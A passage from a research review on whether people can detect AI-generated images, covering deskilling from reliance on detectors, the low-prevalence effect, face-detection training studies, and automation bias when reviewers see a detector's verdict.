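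Help during practice can create the same false impression of learning because it removes effort, which, as Greengrass pointed out, may be what makes learning last. *Test-enhanced learning in medical education* summarises laboratory research in which people remembered more after repeated tests than after repeated study, especially when the tests were spread out over time. Short-answer tests worked better than multiple-choice tests, which take less effort because people only have to recognise the answer rather than recall it. Agreeing with a detector's verdict probably takes even less effort. However, that research is mostly about remembering information, and perceptual skill could behave differently.

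A randomised trial with X-rays suggests that regular testing also helps people retain a visual skill. In *The effect of testing and feedback on the forgetting curves* (2019), 106 medical trainees practised on 80 elbow X-rays. Some then had no tests for a year, while the rest judged 20 X-rays every two months. The untested trainees' performance declined by 8.1% relative to the others, who showed no significant decline whether or not they received feedback on their tests. Together with the mammogram experiment, this suggests that people need feedback to acquire a visual skill but may need only regular practice without feedback to keep it.

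Spacing also matters while people are learning. Frank and colleagues recommend at least one night's sleep between sessions, and preferably two or three days, because sleep helps protect new learning from interference. They think the number of sessions may matter more than the number of images in each. A single afternoon's workshop is therefore a poor format, even if it covers many images.

How much people forget varies widely. *Dermatology undergraduate skin cancer training* followed 30 students whose median score on 25 images of skin lesions rose from 2.5 to 9 during a dermatology course. A year later it was 6, so they had kept a little over half of the gain. In *Passive versus active educational interventions for nevus and melanoma classification* (2025), Spadafora, Pampena and colleagues taught 336 members of the public simple rules for recognising suspicious moles. The share of suspicious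 moles they identified rose from 71% to 86%, and was still 85% a month later. But only 30% of the answers due at the last test came in, and the people who replied may have remembered more than those who didn't. The figures also cover only suspicious moles, so the share may have risen partly because people became readier to call any mole suspicious.

Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023), in *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, found that the skill faded much faster. They tested whether novices could learn to form the quick impression of abnormality that radiologists can get within half a second, sometimes without a visible lesion. Fifteen people judged about 6,500 mammograms over nine sessions, more than 40 times as many as in the experiment by Frank and colleagues. After each mammogram, they were told only whether it was normal or abnormal.

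Their average d′ rose from 0.27 to 0.38, a change too small to rule out chance, and was back at 0.26 after seven to ten days. Nine of the fifteen improved during training, but they too lost most of their gain. The group's response bias lasted longer. It had moved from −0.04 to −0.36, a marked tendency to answer "abnormal", and was still −0.28 at the last test. Raat and colleagues suspect that missing a cancer affected participants more than raising a false alarm. The training images may also have contributed to the bias, since 60% of them were abnormal.

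The ability to sense at first glance that a face "looks generated" could be similarly fragile. Raat and colleagues note that radiologists' ability to form such first impressions correlates with how many cases they read in a year, not how many years they have worked. If the same holds for images online, a moderator's long experience would do little to preserve this ability once a detector had taken over most of the judging.

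### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have delegated work in this way for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 of them fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers varied the level of automation, graded the flying and asked the pilots what they were thinking about. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Use It or Lose It*, the pilots were still good at scanning their instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand, even if they said they seldom practised, but they had lost proficiency in some of the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

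Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills, like riding a bike, tend to stay once people have learned them well through repetition, whereas cognitive skills require people to stop and think about the situation. But the study had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so comparing their flying with and without automation shows only how much their performance drops when it is removed. The evidence for decline is that pilots struggled with tasks the automation normally does for them.

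*Flying the Needles* (2016), a later and larger study, casts doubt on the reassuring half of Casner and colleagues' result. In it, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand, using basic instrument readings. It compared captains and first officers from short-haul fleets with those from long-haul fleets, who make only a few flights a month. Precision differed significantly between the groups, and the researchers concluded that automation erodes fine-motor flying skill. The study did not exactly replicate the earlier work, and the groups may have differed in other ways because pilots were not randomly assigned to fleets.

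Judging a picture involves both kinds of skill. Noticing at a glance that a face looks odd is more like scanning instruments, while asking whether the shadows are consistent, or whether the bridge in Lancaster should have a fence, is more like working out the aircraft's position. If Casner is right, the habit of asking such questions would fade first. The ability to notice oddities at a glance might last longer in someone who had practised for years, as the pilots had, than in Raat's novices after nine sessions.

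### When fakes become rare

A detector can also make people miss more fakes without eroding their skill. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and American airport screeners, and notes that it has been hard to reduce.

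Suppose a platform receives 10,000 images, of which 1,000 are fake, and its detector removes 95% of the fakes and 1% of the genuine images. A reviewer then faces 50 fakes among 8,960 images, or about one in 180. Targets are similarly rare in cancer screening and airport baggage checks, at well below 1%, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). If the reviewer misses 30% of the 50 fakes, 15 get through. A reviewer without a detector who missed 7% of the original 1,000 would let through 70. The platform therefore lets through fewer fakes with the detector, even though its reviewer catches a smaller share of the fakes they see.

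Part of the effect is a change in how readily people call something fake, like the one Josephs and colleagues found when only a fifth of their video clips were fake. Attention also matters. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for common or rare targets and attribute most misses of the rare ones to mind wandering. Neither explanation involves lost ability, so a reviewer affected this way might do as well as ever on a short test with many fakes.

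The effect could even reverse for reviewers who never learn whether they were right. A clinical trial record on SurvivorNet, *Melanoma Clinical Trial*, explains that people who get feedback after every answer usually miss more targets when targets are rare. Without feedback, people usually widen their idea of the target instead. For instance, when blue dots become rare, they begin to call purplish ones blue. A moderator without feedback might likewise start to mistake ordinary photographs for AI-generated ones. The trial aims to find out whether such shifts occur when people judge skin lesions, and the answer for online images can't be assumed.

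Over months, the rarity of fakes could also affect learning. In the example above, a reviewer who looks at 500 images a day would see about 50 fakes without the detector and about three with it. This need not prevent learning, since Frank and colleagues also kept lesions scarce and their participants improved, but those participants got detailed feedback on every image.

### Two predictions about delegation

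These findings support opposite predictions about people who work with a detector. One is that their skill will fade, because delegation takes away what builds and maintains it. If the verdict appears with the image, people don't have to commit to an answer, so they make no mistakes of their own to learn from. If the software removes most fakes, they no longer regularly see fakes alongside genuine images. The fakes that remain are also unrepresentative, and practice on an unrepresentative selection worked badly with hip X-rays. Agreeing with a label takes little effort, so a moderator could look at images all day and still end up much like the trainees who went a year without judging an elbow X-ray.

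The other prediction is that skill will grow, because a reliable verdict gives feedback that many reviewers otherwise lack. The feedback can be very simple. In *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers*, people decided whether a mammogram contained a cancer and heard a sound if they were right. Raat and colleagues cite a study by Hegdé in which novices learned to recognise obvious abnormalities in mammograms after about 600 cases. Seeing the answer first may also be of some use, at least to beginners. *The Synergy of Passive and Active Learning Modes in Adaptive Perceptual Learning* describes earlier research on learning facts, in which people learned most when they first observed correct answers and then had to produce their own.

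Whether a verdict works as feedback depends partly on the detector. A detector that labels nearly every fake shared on social media as genuine would teach people to accept those fakes. Even a correct verdict may teach little if the software relied on texture too fine for people to see, or if it gives only a score for the whole image. Participants in the mammogram experiment learned to find distortions only after seeing where the distortions were.

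Whether people judge an image before or after seeing the AI's verdict probably matters more. Judging first and then seeing the verdict is close to the training in these experiments, while people who see the verdict first may do very little judging themselves. The effect is also likely to differ between beginners and experts. Beginners who work alone without feedback may learn almost nothing, so they have little skill to lose and a detector could help them. Experts can apparently keep their skill by judging images regularly, even without feedback, so they have more to lose if they stop.

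An experiment could settle much of this by randomly assigning beginners and experienced reviewers to see the detector's verdict before they answer, to see it afterwards, or to work without it. It would measure d′ and c without AI at the start and again some months later, on new images of comparable difficulty with the same proportion of fakes, including some that the detector tends to miss. If experienced reviewers who saw the verdict first fell below their starting level while those without a detector held steady, that would be deskilling. If reviewers who answered before seeing the verdict did better at the end than those who worked without a detector, they would have learned something from the verdicts.

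## Whether people can be trained to detect AI-generated images

Training experiments suggest that many people who cannot yet tell generated faces from photographs could learn to. Most have used artefact training, which teaches people to look for specific errors such as malformed hands or impossible shadows. A newer method, global-impression training, teaches them to attend to overall qualities of a face, such as its symmetry or distinctiveness. Both methods have raised scores within about an hour, but researchers know little about how long the improvement lasts or whether it carries over to images from newer generators.

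### Lessons in spotting errors

Early attempts at training achieved little. Nightingale and Farid (2022) showed some participants examples of rendering errors, then asked everyone to judge 128 faces, half of them made by StyleGAN2. *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces* (Chen, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reports that untrained participants mislabelled about half of the fakes and that trained ones did about 10% better. Everyone learned after each answer whether it was right, but accuracy did not improve during the test. Bray and colleagues (2023) tried training people with labelled examples, a list of likely errors, or the same list with reminders. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reports that all three groups scored about 60%, against 51% for untrained people,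 but that the difference was not statistically significant.

Chen, Seo and colleagues had more success training 237 people. Participants judged 32 faces, took a short lesson, judged 32 more, took a second lesson and judged a final 32. One group learned about errors in accessories, skin texture and backgrounds. A second group saw real faces followed by a fake that combined their features, and a third got both kinds of lesson. All three versions worked about equally well. After the first lesson, people caught 71% of the fakes, up from 52%, but recognised 59% of the real faces, down from 64%. The experiment had no untrained group, so practice may explain part of the change.

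The second lesson did not help, and it seems to have harmed the group that studied only errors, whose recognition of real faces fell from 59% to 54%. Among those in that group who had started with better scores, it fell from 76% before training to 54% after both lessons. The better starters in the other two groups still recognised about 70% of real faces at the end, so the tendency of high scorers to do less well on a later test probably does not explain the whole fall. Chen, Seo and colleagues blame the error lessons for showing only fakes. Somebody who studies only fakes does not learn how often genuine photographs have blurred backgrounds or odd-looking earrings.

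*Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (Rehman, Meier and colleagues, 2025) found a larger loss of accuracy on real faces. In the experiment, 95 people learned to examine faces region by region and look for errors, while 89 others had a coffee break. The trained group then caught 79% of the fakes, compared with 58% for the others, but recognised only 63% of the real faces, compared with 78%. Its overall accuracy was 71% rather than 68%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Most of the improvement in catching fakes came on StyleGAN2 faces, where the share caught rose from 25% to 63%, though each half of the test contained only four of them. People already caught about nine in ten of the diffusion fakes before the lesson.

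Gray and colleagues tested whether super-recognisers, who score far above average on tests of face memory and matching, would do better. Their two experiments included 283 super-recognisers and 381 people of ordinary ability, and used faces from StyleGAN3, the successor to StyleGAN2. Some participants first had about five minutes of training. They saw six fakes with flaws such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, judged ten faces with feedback, and then saw the flaws again.

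In the first experiment, super-recognisers caught 64% of the fakes with training and 41% without it. Ordinary viewers caught 51% with training and 31% without. The trained and untrained groups were different people, but greater talent does not explain the trained super-recognisers' advantage, because they scored slightly lower on some face tests. Their d′, a measure of how well people tell real faces from fake ones, was 0.74, against 0.02 for untrained super-recognisers. Zero is chance. For ordinary viewers, training raised d′ from −0.49 to −0.07, which means that untrained people tended to mistake fake faces for real ones and real faces for fake, while trained people were guessing.

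In the second experiment, people saw a real face beside a fake and had to pick the fake, so a tendency to call faces fake could not help them. Trained super-recognisers were right 64% of the time, compared with 54% for untrained ones. Trained ordinary viewers were right 48% of the time, compared with 42% for untrained ones. These gains were smaller than those on fakes in the first experiment, but they show that training did more than make people suspicious. Trained people also took nearly twice as long over each face in the first experiment, so some of the benefit may have come from looking longer.

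All of these experiments used faces. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five kinds of lesson using a wider range of pictures, including everyday activities and fakes that had gone viral. It analysed answers from 1,112 Americans. People who read five short tips caught 69% of the fakes, compared with 61% for people who had no lesson. Adding an example picture to each tip raised the figure to 74%. A timed game of finding the error, ten practice images with feedback, and a short explanation of how generators work made no significant difference. Ten images is very little practice compared with the hundreds of X-rays judged by the students who learned to spot hip fractures.

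The evidence from Geissler and colleagues does not establish their conclusion that the lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images. People who saw the illustrated tips recognised 80% of real images, against 84% for those with no lesson. That difference is compatible with anything from a gain of about one point to a loss of about nine. When the researchers repeated the study with 561 people, the illustrated tips again raised the share of fakes caught by about 13 points, this time with no visible drop in recognition of real images. The game now helped people catch fakes too, but those who played it recognised only 75% of real images, against 83% for those with no lesson.

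### A closer look at the intelligence analysts

The participants most like professional reviewers were the 32 US intelligence analysts whom Kamali and colleagues tested. An expert gave them a half-hour lesson with 50 generated images and seven real ones. The expert covered errors of anatomy, style, function, physics and culture, and warned against relying on any single clue. The real images also had flaws, such as compression marks, to teach the analysts that a flaw does not prove an image is fake. The analysts judged 40 images before the lesson and 40 afterwards. Each image was either a real photograph or generated by a diffusion model from 2024 or earlier.

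Kamali and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from a baseline of 72%, mainly because accuracy on real images rose by 14 points. That would make this lesson a striking exception to the usual pattern. But the figures do not measure the effect of the lesson. Half the analysts saw image set A first and set B second, and the others saw them in the opposite order. Let T be the effect of the lesson and D the amount by which set A is easier than set B. Then, if the two groups are equally able,

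gain of the group that finished on A = T + D

gain of the group that finished on B = T − D

The 9 points are the difference between these two gains, 2D. Subtracting one gain from the other cancels the effect of the lesson and leaves only the difficulty of the images. The experiment was meant to find T, which is the average of the two gains. The paper's coefficients put T at about 5.5 points overall, with roughly 8 points on fakes and 3 on real images. The paper's breakdown by forensic experience agrees with this lower figure. Its three similarly sized groups gained 9.2, 5.4 and 2.0 points, an average of 5.5.

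The lesson still seems to have worked. In a separate analysis in the paper, which averages over the two orders correctly, d′ rose by 0.36 and c fell by 0.12, a change in c small enough to be due to chance. Accuracy on real images did not fall, but the claim that real images drove the improvement is not supported. Five of the test images had also appeared in the lesson, which could have raised scores a little, and the paper's check for this relies on the same mistaken comparison.

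The analysts' starting scores also bear on how much skill professionals have to lose. Before the lesson, they were about as accurate as members of the public had been on a larger set that included the same images. Those with some forensic experience scored about 74% and those with none about 63%, but each group had only roughly ten people. Working as an analyst apparently does not, by itself, make someone good at judging generated images by eye, much as years at border control do not make people better at comparing faces.

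### Better discrimination or more suspicion

This table separates better discrimination (a rise in d′) from greater suspicion (a fall in c). All the tests took place immediately after training or, in the study by Chen, Seo and colleagues, after the first lesson.

| Training | Images | Fakes caught | Real images recognised | Change in d′ | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Seo and colleagues | StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 faces | 52% → 71% | 64% → 59% | +0.39 | −0.32 |
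| Rehman and colleagues | StyleGAN2 and diffusion faces | 58% → 79% | 78% → 63% | +0.15 | −0.53 |
| Gray and colleagues, ordinary viewers | StyleGAN3 faces | 31% → 51% | about 54% → 48% | +0.42 | −0.35 |
| Gray and colleagues, super-recognisers | StyleGAN3 faces | 41% → 64% | about 63% → 63% | +0.71 | −0.34 |
| Geissler and colleagues, illustrated tips | Varied scenes and portraits | 61% → 74% | 84% → 80% | +0.21 | −0.26 |
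| Geissler and colleagues, repeat study | Varied scenes and portraits | 68% → 81% | 83% → 83% | +0.39 | −0.20 |
| Kamali and colleagues | Diffusion images of people | 78% → 86% | 64% → 67% | +0.36 | −0.12 |

For Rehman, Gray and Geissler, the first number in each pair comes from a separate untrained group. Gray and Kamali calculated d′ and c from individual participants' answers, while the other values come from applying the formulas to group averages. The real-image figures for Gray are estimates from the published d′ and c.

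Discrimination improved in every row, so artefact training does teach people something. But suspicion also rose in every row, and in the experiment by Rehman and colleagues it accounts for most of the extra fakes caught. If the untrained group had been as suspicious as the trained group but no better at telling the images apart, it would have caught about 77% of the fakes. The trained group caught 79%.

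Most of these groups began with a leaning towards "real", so more suspicion helps in a test where half or more of the images are fake. It would do more harm in an ordinary feed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images are fake and people perform as they did for Rehman and colleagues. Trained people would catch about 40 of the fakes instead of 29, but would wrongly flag about 350 genuine images instead of 205. Their overall accuracy would fall from 77% to 64%. A newsroom that sends doubtful pictures for further checks might accept the extra false alarms, but a platform that removes pictures on a reviewer's judgement alone probably should not.

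### A clue that people read backwards

Artefact training teaches people to look for mistakes in generated images. But the ordinary viewers tested by Gray and colleagues did worse than guessing. Failing to see the mistakes does not easily explain this result, because someone who sees no difference between real and generated images should be right about half the time. People who are reliably wrong must be responding to a real difference and drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

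That difference seems to be that GAN faces are more typical than real ones. Psychologists picture each face as a point in a space whose dimensions are the ways faces vary, with the average face at the centre. Real faces are most common near the centre, but many lie further out. Training a GAN reinforces the most common features, so its faces are closer to the average. They tend to look more symmetrical and better proportioned than real faces, and are harder to remember.

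Untrained viewers misread these qualities because a typical face feels familiar, even to someone who has never seen it, and familiar faces seem real. A crooked or memorable face looks a little odd, and people who have been told to expect fakes treat oddness as evidence of a fake. In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) found hyperrealism in white faces. The effect may be strongest in these faces because they dominate the training data. Participants who made the most errors were also the most confident.

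Viewers who misread a clue could improve simply by reversing how they interpret it. Suppose 60% of generated faces look typical, but only 40% of real ones do. Someone who calls typical faces real and all the others fake will be right 40% of the time, with a d′ of about −0.5. If the same person reverses the rule, accuracy rises to 60% and d′ to about +0.5, with no improvement in eyesight or attention. If the untrained viewers in Gray's experiment had reversed every answer, their average d′ would have risen from −0.49 to +0.49, far better than artefact training achieved.

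Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) built a training method on this finding in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*. They directed 45 people's attention to six qualities of a face, but gave no explicit instructions for using them. According to Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), the six were distinctiveness, memorability, expressiveness, symmetry, proportionality and attractiveness. AI faces tend to have less of the first three and more of the last three than real faces, according to Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science*.

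All 45 people improved on faces they had not seen in training. Their average accuracy nearly doubled, and the best became almost perfect. A control study in which people took the test twice ruled out practice as the explanation. Accuracy can nearly double only if it starts at about 50% or below, which is no better than guessing on a test with two possible answers, so this result fits the idea that people had been misreading the clue. If the test weighted real and generated faces equally, more suspicion could not explain the gain, because someone who called every face fake would be right only half the time. After training, people's confidence also began to match their accuracy.

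A Canadian team repeated the training online with new participants. MacLaurin reports in *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* that accuracy rose by "nearly 30 per cent" in under an hour. This probably means percentage points, because Eric Mah, one of the researchers, said that the new group improved as much as the first. The participants also became faster, whereas Gray's trainees slowed down. That makes sense if Gray's trainees learned to inspect details and the Canadian participants learned to interpret their first impressions differently.

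Researchers at the University of Southampton reached a similar result with their DISCERN-AI course. The university's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes a three-part session of 15 to 20 minutes. People first learn that proportionate and familiar faces are more likely to be AI-generated, and memorable ones more likely to be real. They then learn useful clues that they tend to overlook, such as a highly polished image. Finally, they learn to ignore smooth skin and smiles, which do not help tell real faces from AI-generated ones.

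*Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four preregistered experiments on the course, with 661 people and StyleGAN2 faces. One tested the same people before and after the course, and the others compared them with people who did a different task. People performed below chance every time without the course, and above chance with it. They caught more fakes and wrongly flagged fewer real faces, which is good evidence that they were better at telling real faces from fake ones.

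The advice about smooth skin contradicts many artefact lessons. The tips that Geissler and colleagues used describe glossy skin as a sign of a fake, and Rehman and colleagues told trainees to look for unnaturally smooth texture. The advice and the lessons could both be right about different images, since Geissler and colleagues drew most of their examples from a diffusion model, while DISCERN-AI deals with StyleGAN2. Not everyone misreads faces without training. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, most participants said they had looked at texture, such as a lack of blemishes, and they did better than people in earlier studies.

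Dolan (2026), in *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*, describes research suggesting that super-recognisers already make some use of typicality, unconsciously sensing that generated faces are unusually average. Gray's results fit this account. The lesson about visible errors helped super-recognisers about as much as it helped others, but it should have helped them less if they had already been relying on those errors. Super-recognisers who learned both methods might therefore do even better. People without their talent can also improve with experience. According to University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*, the researchers began to get a feel for which faces looked generated after working with them for some time.

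### Whether the skill carries over to newer generators

The best results for global-impression training come from StyleGAN faces, and Dawel told the Australian National University that the team still needs to find out whether the training works on other AI-generated faces. The paper argues that overall qualities could be a more durable guide than errors because they reflect biases built into generative AI. That is plausible for any system that learns common patterns from a large collection of faces, but generators other than StyleGAN may have different biases.

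Adobe Firefly is a possible exception, since people rated its faces as slightly more distinctive than real ones. Anyone trained to treat distinctive faces as probably real would have been slightly misled. Gauthier (2026), in *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent*, also argues that typicality is not a sufficient explanation. That study compared poor-quality webcam photographs with ChatGPT-4o faces made to look similar. Unlike StyleGAN, current chatbots take written instructions, so a user can ask for uneven features, bad lighting and an awkward expression. If such requests made fakes less typical than real portraits, trained people could score below chance while untrained people scored above it.

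The method is also limited to faces. Dawel's six qualities would have been little help with the Lancaster picture, because a damaged bridge has no expression or familiar average shape. Kamali and colleagues taught people to spot a wider range of errors, and some of these, including impossible structures and inconsistent lighting, are more relevant to such scenes.

Evidence on whether artefact training transfers is mixed. Chen, Seo and colleagues used only StyleGAN3 fakes in their lessons, but half of the fakes in the test came from StyleGAN2 and had no obvious errors. Before training, people called about 36% of these StyleGAN2 fakes fake, the same proportion as for real faces, so they could not tell them apart. After the first lesson, they flagged about 59% of the StyleGAN2 fakes and 41% of the real faces, so d′ rose from zero to about 0.45. Chen, Seo and colleagues stress how much better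 people did on StyleGAN3, but these figures suggest that some of what people learned carried over to StyleGAN2.

That was transfer from a newer generator to an older, related one. Kamali's lesson and test both used images from Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Firefly. Geissler's illustrated tips relied mostly on DALL-E 3 but helped people detect fakes from several sources, which is a little more encouraging. The published results of these experiments don't cover newer and better generators such as Gemini-3-Pro-Image and Flux-2-Max.

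Errors may also vanish. Gray and colleagues point to research on morphs, pictures that blend two people's faces so that both can use the same identity document. In one study, researchers left in visible flaws such as blurred hair and jawlines, and teaching people to look for them worked. In another, researchers removed such flaws and taught people to look for subtler ones, such as smooth skin, but the training failed. Makers of fakes can avoid obvious flaws by keeping only their best picture. Scientific American notes that a software update or a different prompt can also make an error disappear.

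Images from newer generators are not always harder to detect. Gray and colleagues suggest that their participants did worse than those in earlier studies because StyleGAN3 is more realistic than StyleGAN2. But Chen and Seo's participants found StyleGAN3 images much easier to detect, probably because the StyleGAN2 images in that experiment had so few visible errors. An organisation should therefore test its staff on the kind of images they receive, rather than rely on a course's success with a particular generator.

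### How long the training lasts

Gray, Kamali, Rehman and Chen and Seo tested people only on the day of the training. Geissler and colleagues tested their participants again two weeks later, on new images. In the main study, people who had seen the illustrated tips caught 68% of the fakes and people who had received no lesson caught 64%, a difference that was no longer significant. In the repeat study, the figures were 78% and 69%, a significant difference. The main study's result is less certain because about a third of its participants did not return.

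Some of the lasting effect in the repeat study may have been suspicion rather than skill. Straight after the lesson, d′ was about 0.39 higher in the group with illustrated tips than in the group without a lesson, and two weeks later it was about 0.16 higher. The difference in c hardly changed, going from −0.20 to −0.18. The novices who judged mammograms at a glance likewise lost their skill but kept most of their new leaning. These differences are small, and the main study does not show the same pattern. Still, a trainer who checked only how many fakes people caught could mistake lasting suspicion for skill.

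In two of the DISCERN-AI experiments, people who took a shortened version of the course still performed above chance on a second test after 20 days. The effect may have lasted better than the mammogram skill, which faded quickly, because the course mostly corrects a belief. People can easily remember that typical faces are more likely to be fake, and an employer could remind staff of this in one sentence, whereas an ability that people cannot put into words needs practice. However, the course also includes practice with examples, and the experiments do not show which part lasted.

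Twenty days is short compared with a reviewer's career, and Dawel told the Australian National University that the team is still working on making the benefits last. Most of these courses were a single session or a few minutes of instruction, and a longer course with spaced sessions and regular tests might work better. But people who kept the skill would still need new examples if the fakes changed, and somebody would have to know for certain which examples were fake.

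### Software can use the same clues

The University of Southampton also reports that computer models trained on the DISCERN-AI clues identified faces with 94% accuracy, better than the people who took the course. The clues evidently contain much more information than people use. People may misjudge how symmetrical or memorable a face is, or they may combine accurate judgments badly. Software can give each clue a consistent weight and does not get tired.

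This further weakens the case for training people to replace software on clean portraits from a known generator, where conventional detectors already do very well. It also weakens one of Dawel's arguments for training people, that nobody can inspect how algorithms make decisions. If a model uses a handful of named qualities, a reviewer could see that it flagged a face for being unusually symmetrical and forgettable, and could then disagree.

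The better argument for training is that people can catch some of the software's mistakes, but that depends on which clues people and software each use. If both rely on typicality, both could accept a fake with a crooked nose and reject a real person with very regular features. Combining their judgements would then help less than their separate accuracy scores suggest. A person who looks for typicality might be more useful alongside a detector that relies on fine texture, because symmetry and proportion should survive compression better than texture does. Gray and colleagues propose using trained super-recognisers to interpret detectors' output, but describe the idea as unexplored.

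These experiments make never-skilling a more serious possibility for people who work with detectors than their untrained scores suggest. Somebody who guesses at StyleGAN faces today might be able to judge them fairly well after a 20-minute course, but may never take it if a detector seems to make it unnecessary. The loss would be easy to repair as long as the clues taught in the course still worked. An employer would need to test the course on recent fakes before running it again, because if a clue had come to indicate the opposite, trained staff could judge images less accurately than untrained staff.

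## What an AI verdict does to a person's judgement

People who check images for a living often see a detector's verdict before they decide, and experiments show that a verdict sways people even when it is worthless. But people also reject much correct advice, and in some experiments the person and the software together did worse than the software alone.

### Following the detector too much or too little

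Automation bias can lead a reviewer to accept a false alarm or miss a fake that the detector did not flag. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers in aviation and task monitoring found both errors with automated systems that did not use AI. People may overlook signs that the system is wrong, or they may believe it judges better than they do. The size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

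In research on alarms, compliance means acting on a warning, and reliance means taking no action because the system gives no warning or reports that all is well. *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work in which the rate of false alarms affected compliance but not reliance, while the rate of misses affected reliance but not compliance. A moderator who is tired of false alarms might therefore ignore a detector's warnings and still treat the absence of a warning as proof that a picture is genuine.

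A reviewer can also reject correct advice, for example by publishing a fake that the detector flagged. Organisations may worry less about this error because it looks like independent thinking, but it wastes the detector's correct advice.

A person can agree with a wrong verdict without being biased. Someone who can't tell StyleGAN faces from photographs, and who has a detector that is right 97% of the time, should follow the detector, even though they will repeat its mistakes. People are biased when they give a verdict more weight than the detector's accuracy justifies, or skip a check that would have helped. It is hard to tell bias from reasonable reliance in experiments because participants rarely know how accurate the detector is, and researchers sometimes mislead them about it.

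### Worthless verdicts on faces

Zhou and colleagues showed 390 Americans two sets of 32 faces, half of them synthetic. Each face came with a verdict of "real" or "synthetic" from an imaginary detector. The researchers told participants that one set's detector wrongly flagged 3% of real images and the other's wrongly flagged 30%. In fact, the verdicts in both sets were right exactly half the time for both real and synthetic faces, so they gave no information about which faces were real.

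Averaged over all the conditions, people called a face real 71% of the time when the verdict was "real" and 42% of the time when it was "synthetic". The verdicts alone produced this 29-point difference, although people rated their trust in the two detectors at only 3.6 and 3.75 on a seven-point scale.

Zhou and colleagues think people may treat the absence of a warning as a sign of truth, which would explain why they accepted "real" verdicts more often. A simpler explanation is that people probably lean towards calling StyleGAN2 faces real even without a verdict, as the Florida students did for about 68% of them. The experiment by Zhou and colleagues can't show which kind of verdict is more persuasive, because nobody in it judged faces without a verdict.

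The detector's stated error rate affected how often participants followed its verdicts. Some participants first read two reports of harm from deepfakes. The others sensibly followed "synthetic" verdicts less often when they believed the detector gave many false alarms (53% against 59%), but they followed "real" verdicts more often (74% against 67%). They may have assumed that a detector that gives many false alarms misses few fakes. That is true of a good detector whose threshold has been lowered, but a poor detector can give many false alarms and still miss many fakes.

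Participants who had read the reports followed "synthetic" verdicts more often when they came from the detector with many false alarms (63% against 57%). Zhou and colleagues suggest that a sense of danger made people prefer excessive caution. But the reports did not make readers rate the risk any higher, so the reason for the reversal is unclear.

Whether these people trusted the detectors too much depends on whether we judge the detectors by their description or their actual performance. Suppose a detector flagged only 3% of real faces and caught half of the fakes, as its description said. In a test where half the faces were fake, about 94% of the faces it flagged would be fake. People accepted such a detector's alarms less than 60% of the time, which was too little trust given the description, but too much given that the verdicts were no better than coin flips.

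*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) used faces from the same collection, but only ones that most people had judged correctly in the past. Each of the 295 participants judged 80 faces, with guidance that supposedly came either from AI or from people. The guidance was again right half the time. People with AI guidance agreed with it, on average, on 30.5 of the 40 faces where it was right and 17.9 of the 40 where it was wrong.

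In Pearson and colleagues' study, participants were right 76% of the time when the AI guidance was correct and 55% when it was wrong, which is 9 points above and 12 points below the 67% baseline the paper takes from earlier work. The gain may be smaller and the loss larger, because the paper also lists earlier scores for the chosen faces that average about 72%. Pearson and colleagues conclude that participants used the guidance strategically, relying on it more when it was useful, but the figures do not show this. Someone who ignored the guidance and was right 67% of the time would still agree with more of the correct verdicts (about 27) than the wrong ones (about 13).

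Pearson and colleagues report a d′ of 0.87 for people with AI guidance, close to the 0.88 or so of a person who is right 67% of the time with no leaning. They also report a c of −0.32, which measures a leaning towards agreeing with the guidance, whichever answer it gave. This is because they counted a hit when someone was right with correct guidance and a false alarm when someone was wrong with incorrect guidance, and in both cases the person agreed with the guidance. They interpret the c value instead as a leaning towards calling faces real.

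If 67% is the right baseline, people were about as good at telling the faces apart as they would have been alone. With the guidance, they needed less evidence to call a face fake when it was labelled "synthetic" and more when it was labelled "real". Shifting the threshold this way is a reasonable response to an informative verdict, but here it didn't help them.

Whether the guidance supposedly came from AI or from people made no significant difference to how often participants followed it. But among those with AI guidance, people with more favourable attitudes to AI had a lower d′, which, as calculated here, means they were worse at telling good guidance from bad. Trust in other people had no such effect among those with human guidance.

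Showing people the reasons for a verdict does not reliably solve the problem. *Understanding the Role of Visual Explanations in Human-AI Collaborations* (2026) reports an online experiment in which 381 UK residents judged deepfake faces with AI advice. Visual explanations made them more accurate and more trusting, but they still often accepted wrong advice and rejected correct advice.

### When people change their minds

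In *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI*, Farooq and de Vreese (2025) showed 292 UK participants ten images each, for ten seconds apiece. The images had circulated as disinformation or resembled ones that had. Participants judged each image and rated their confidence from 1 to 7 before they saw the verdict of Hive Moderation, a commercial detector. They could then change their answer.

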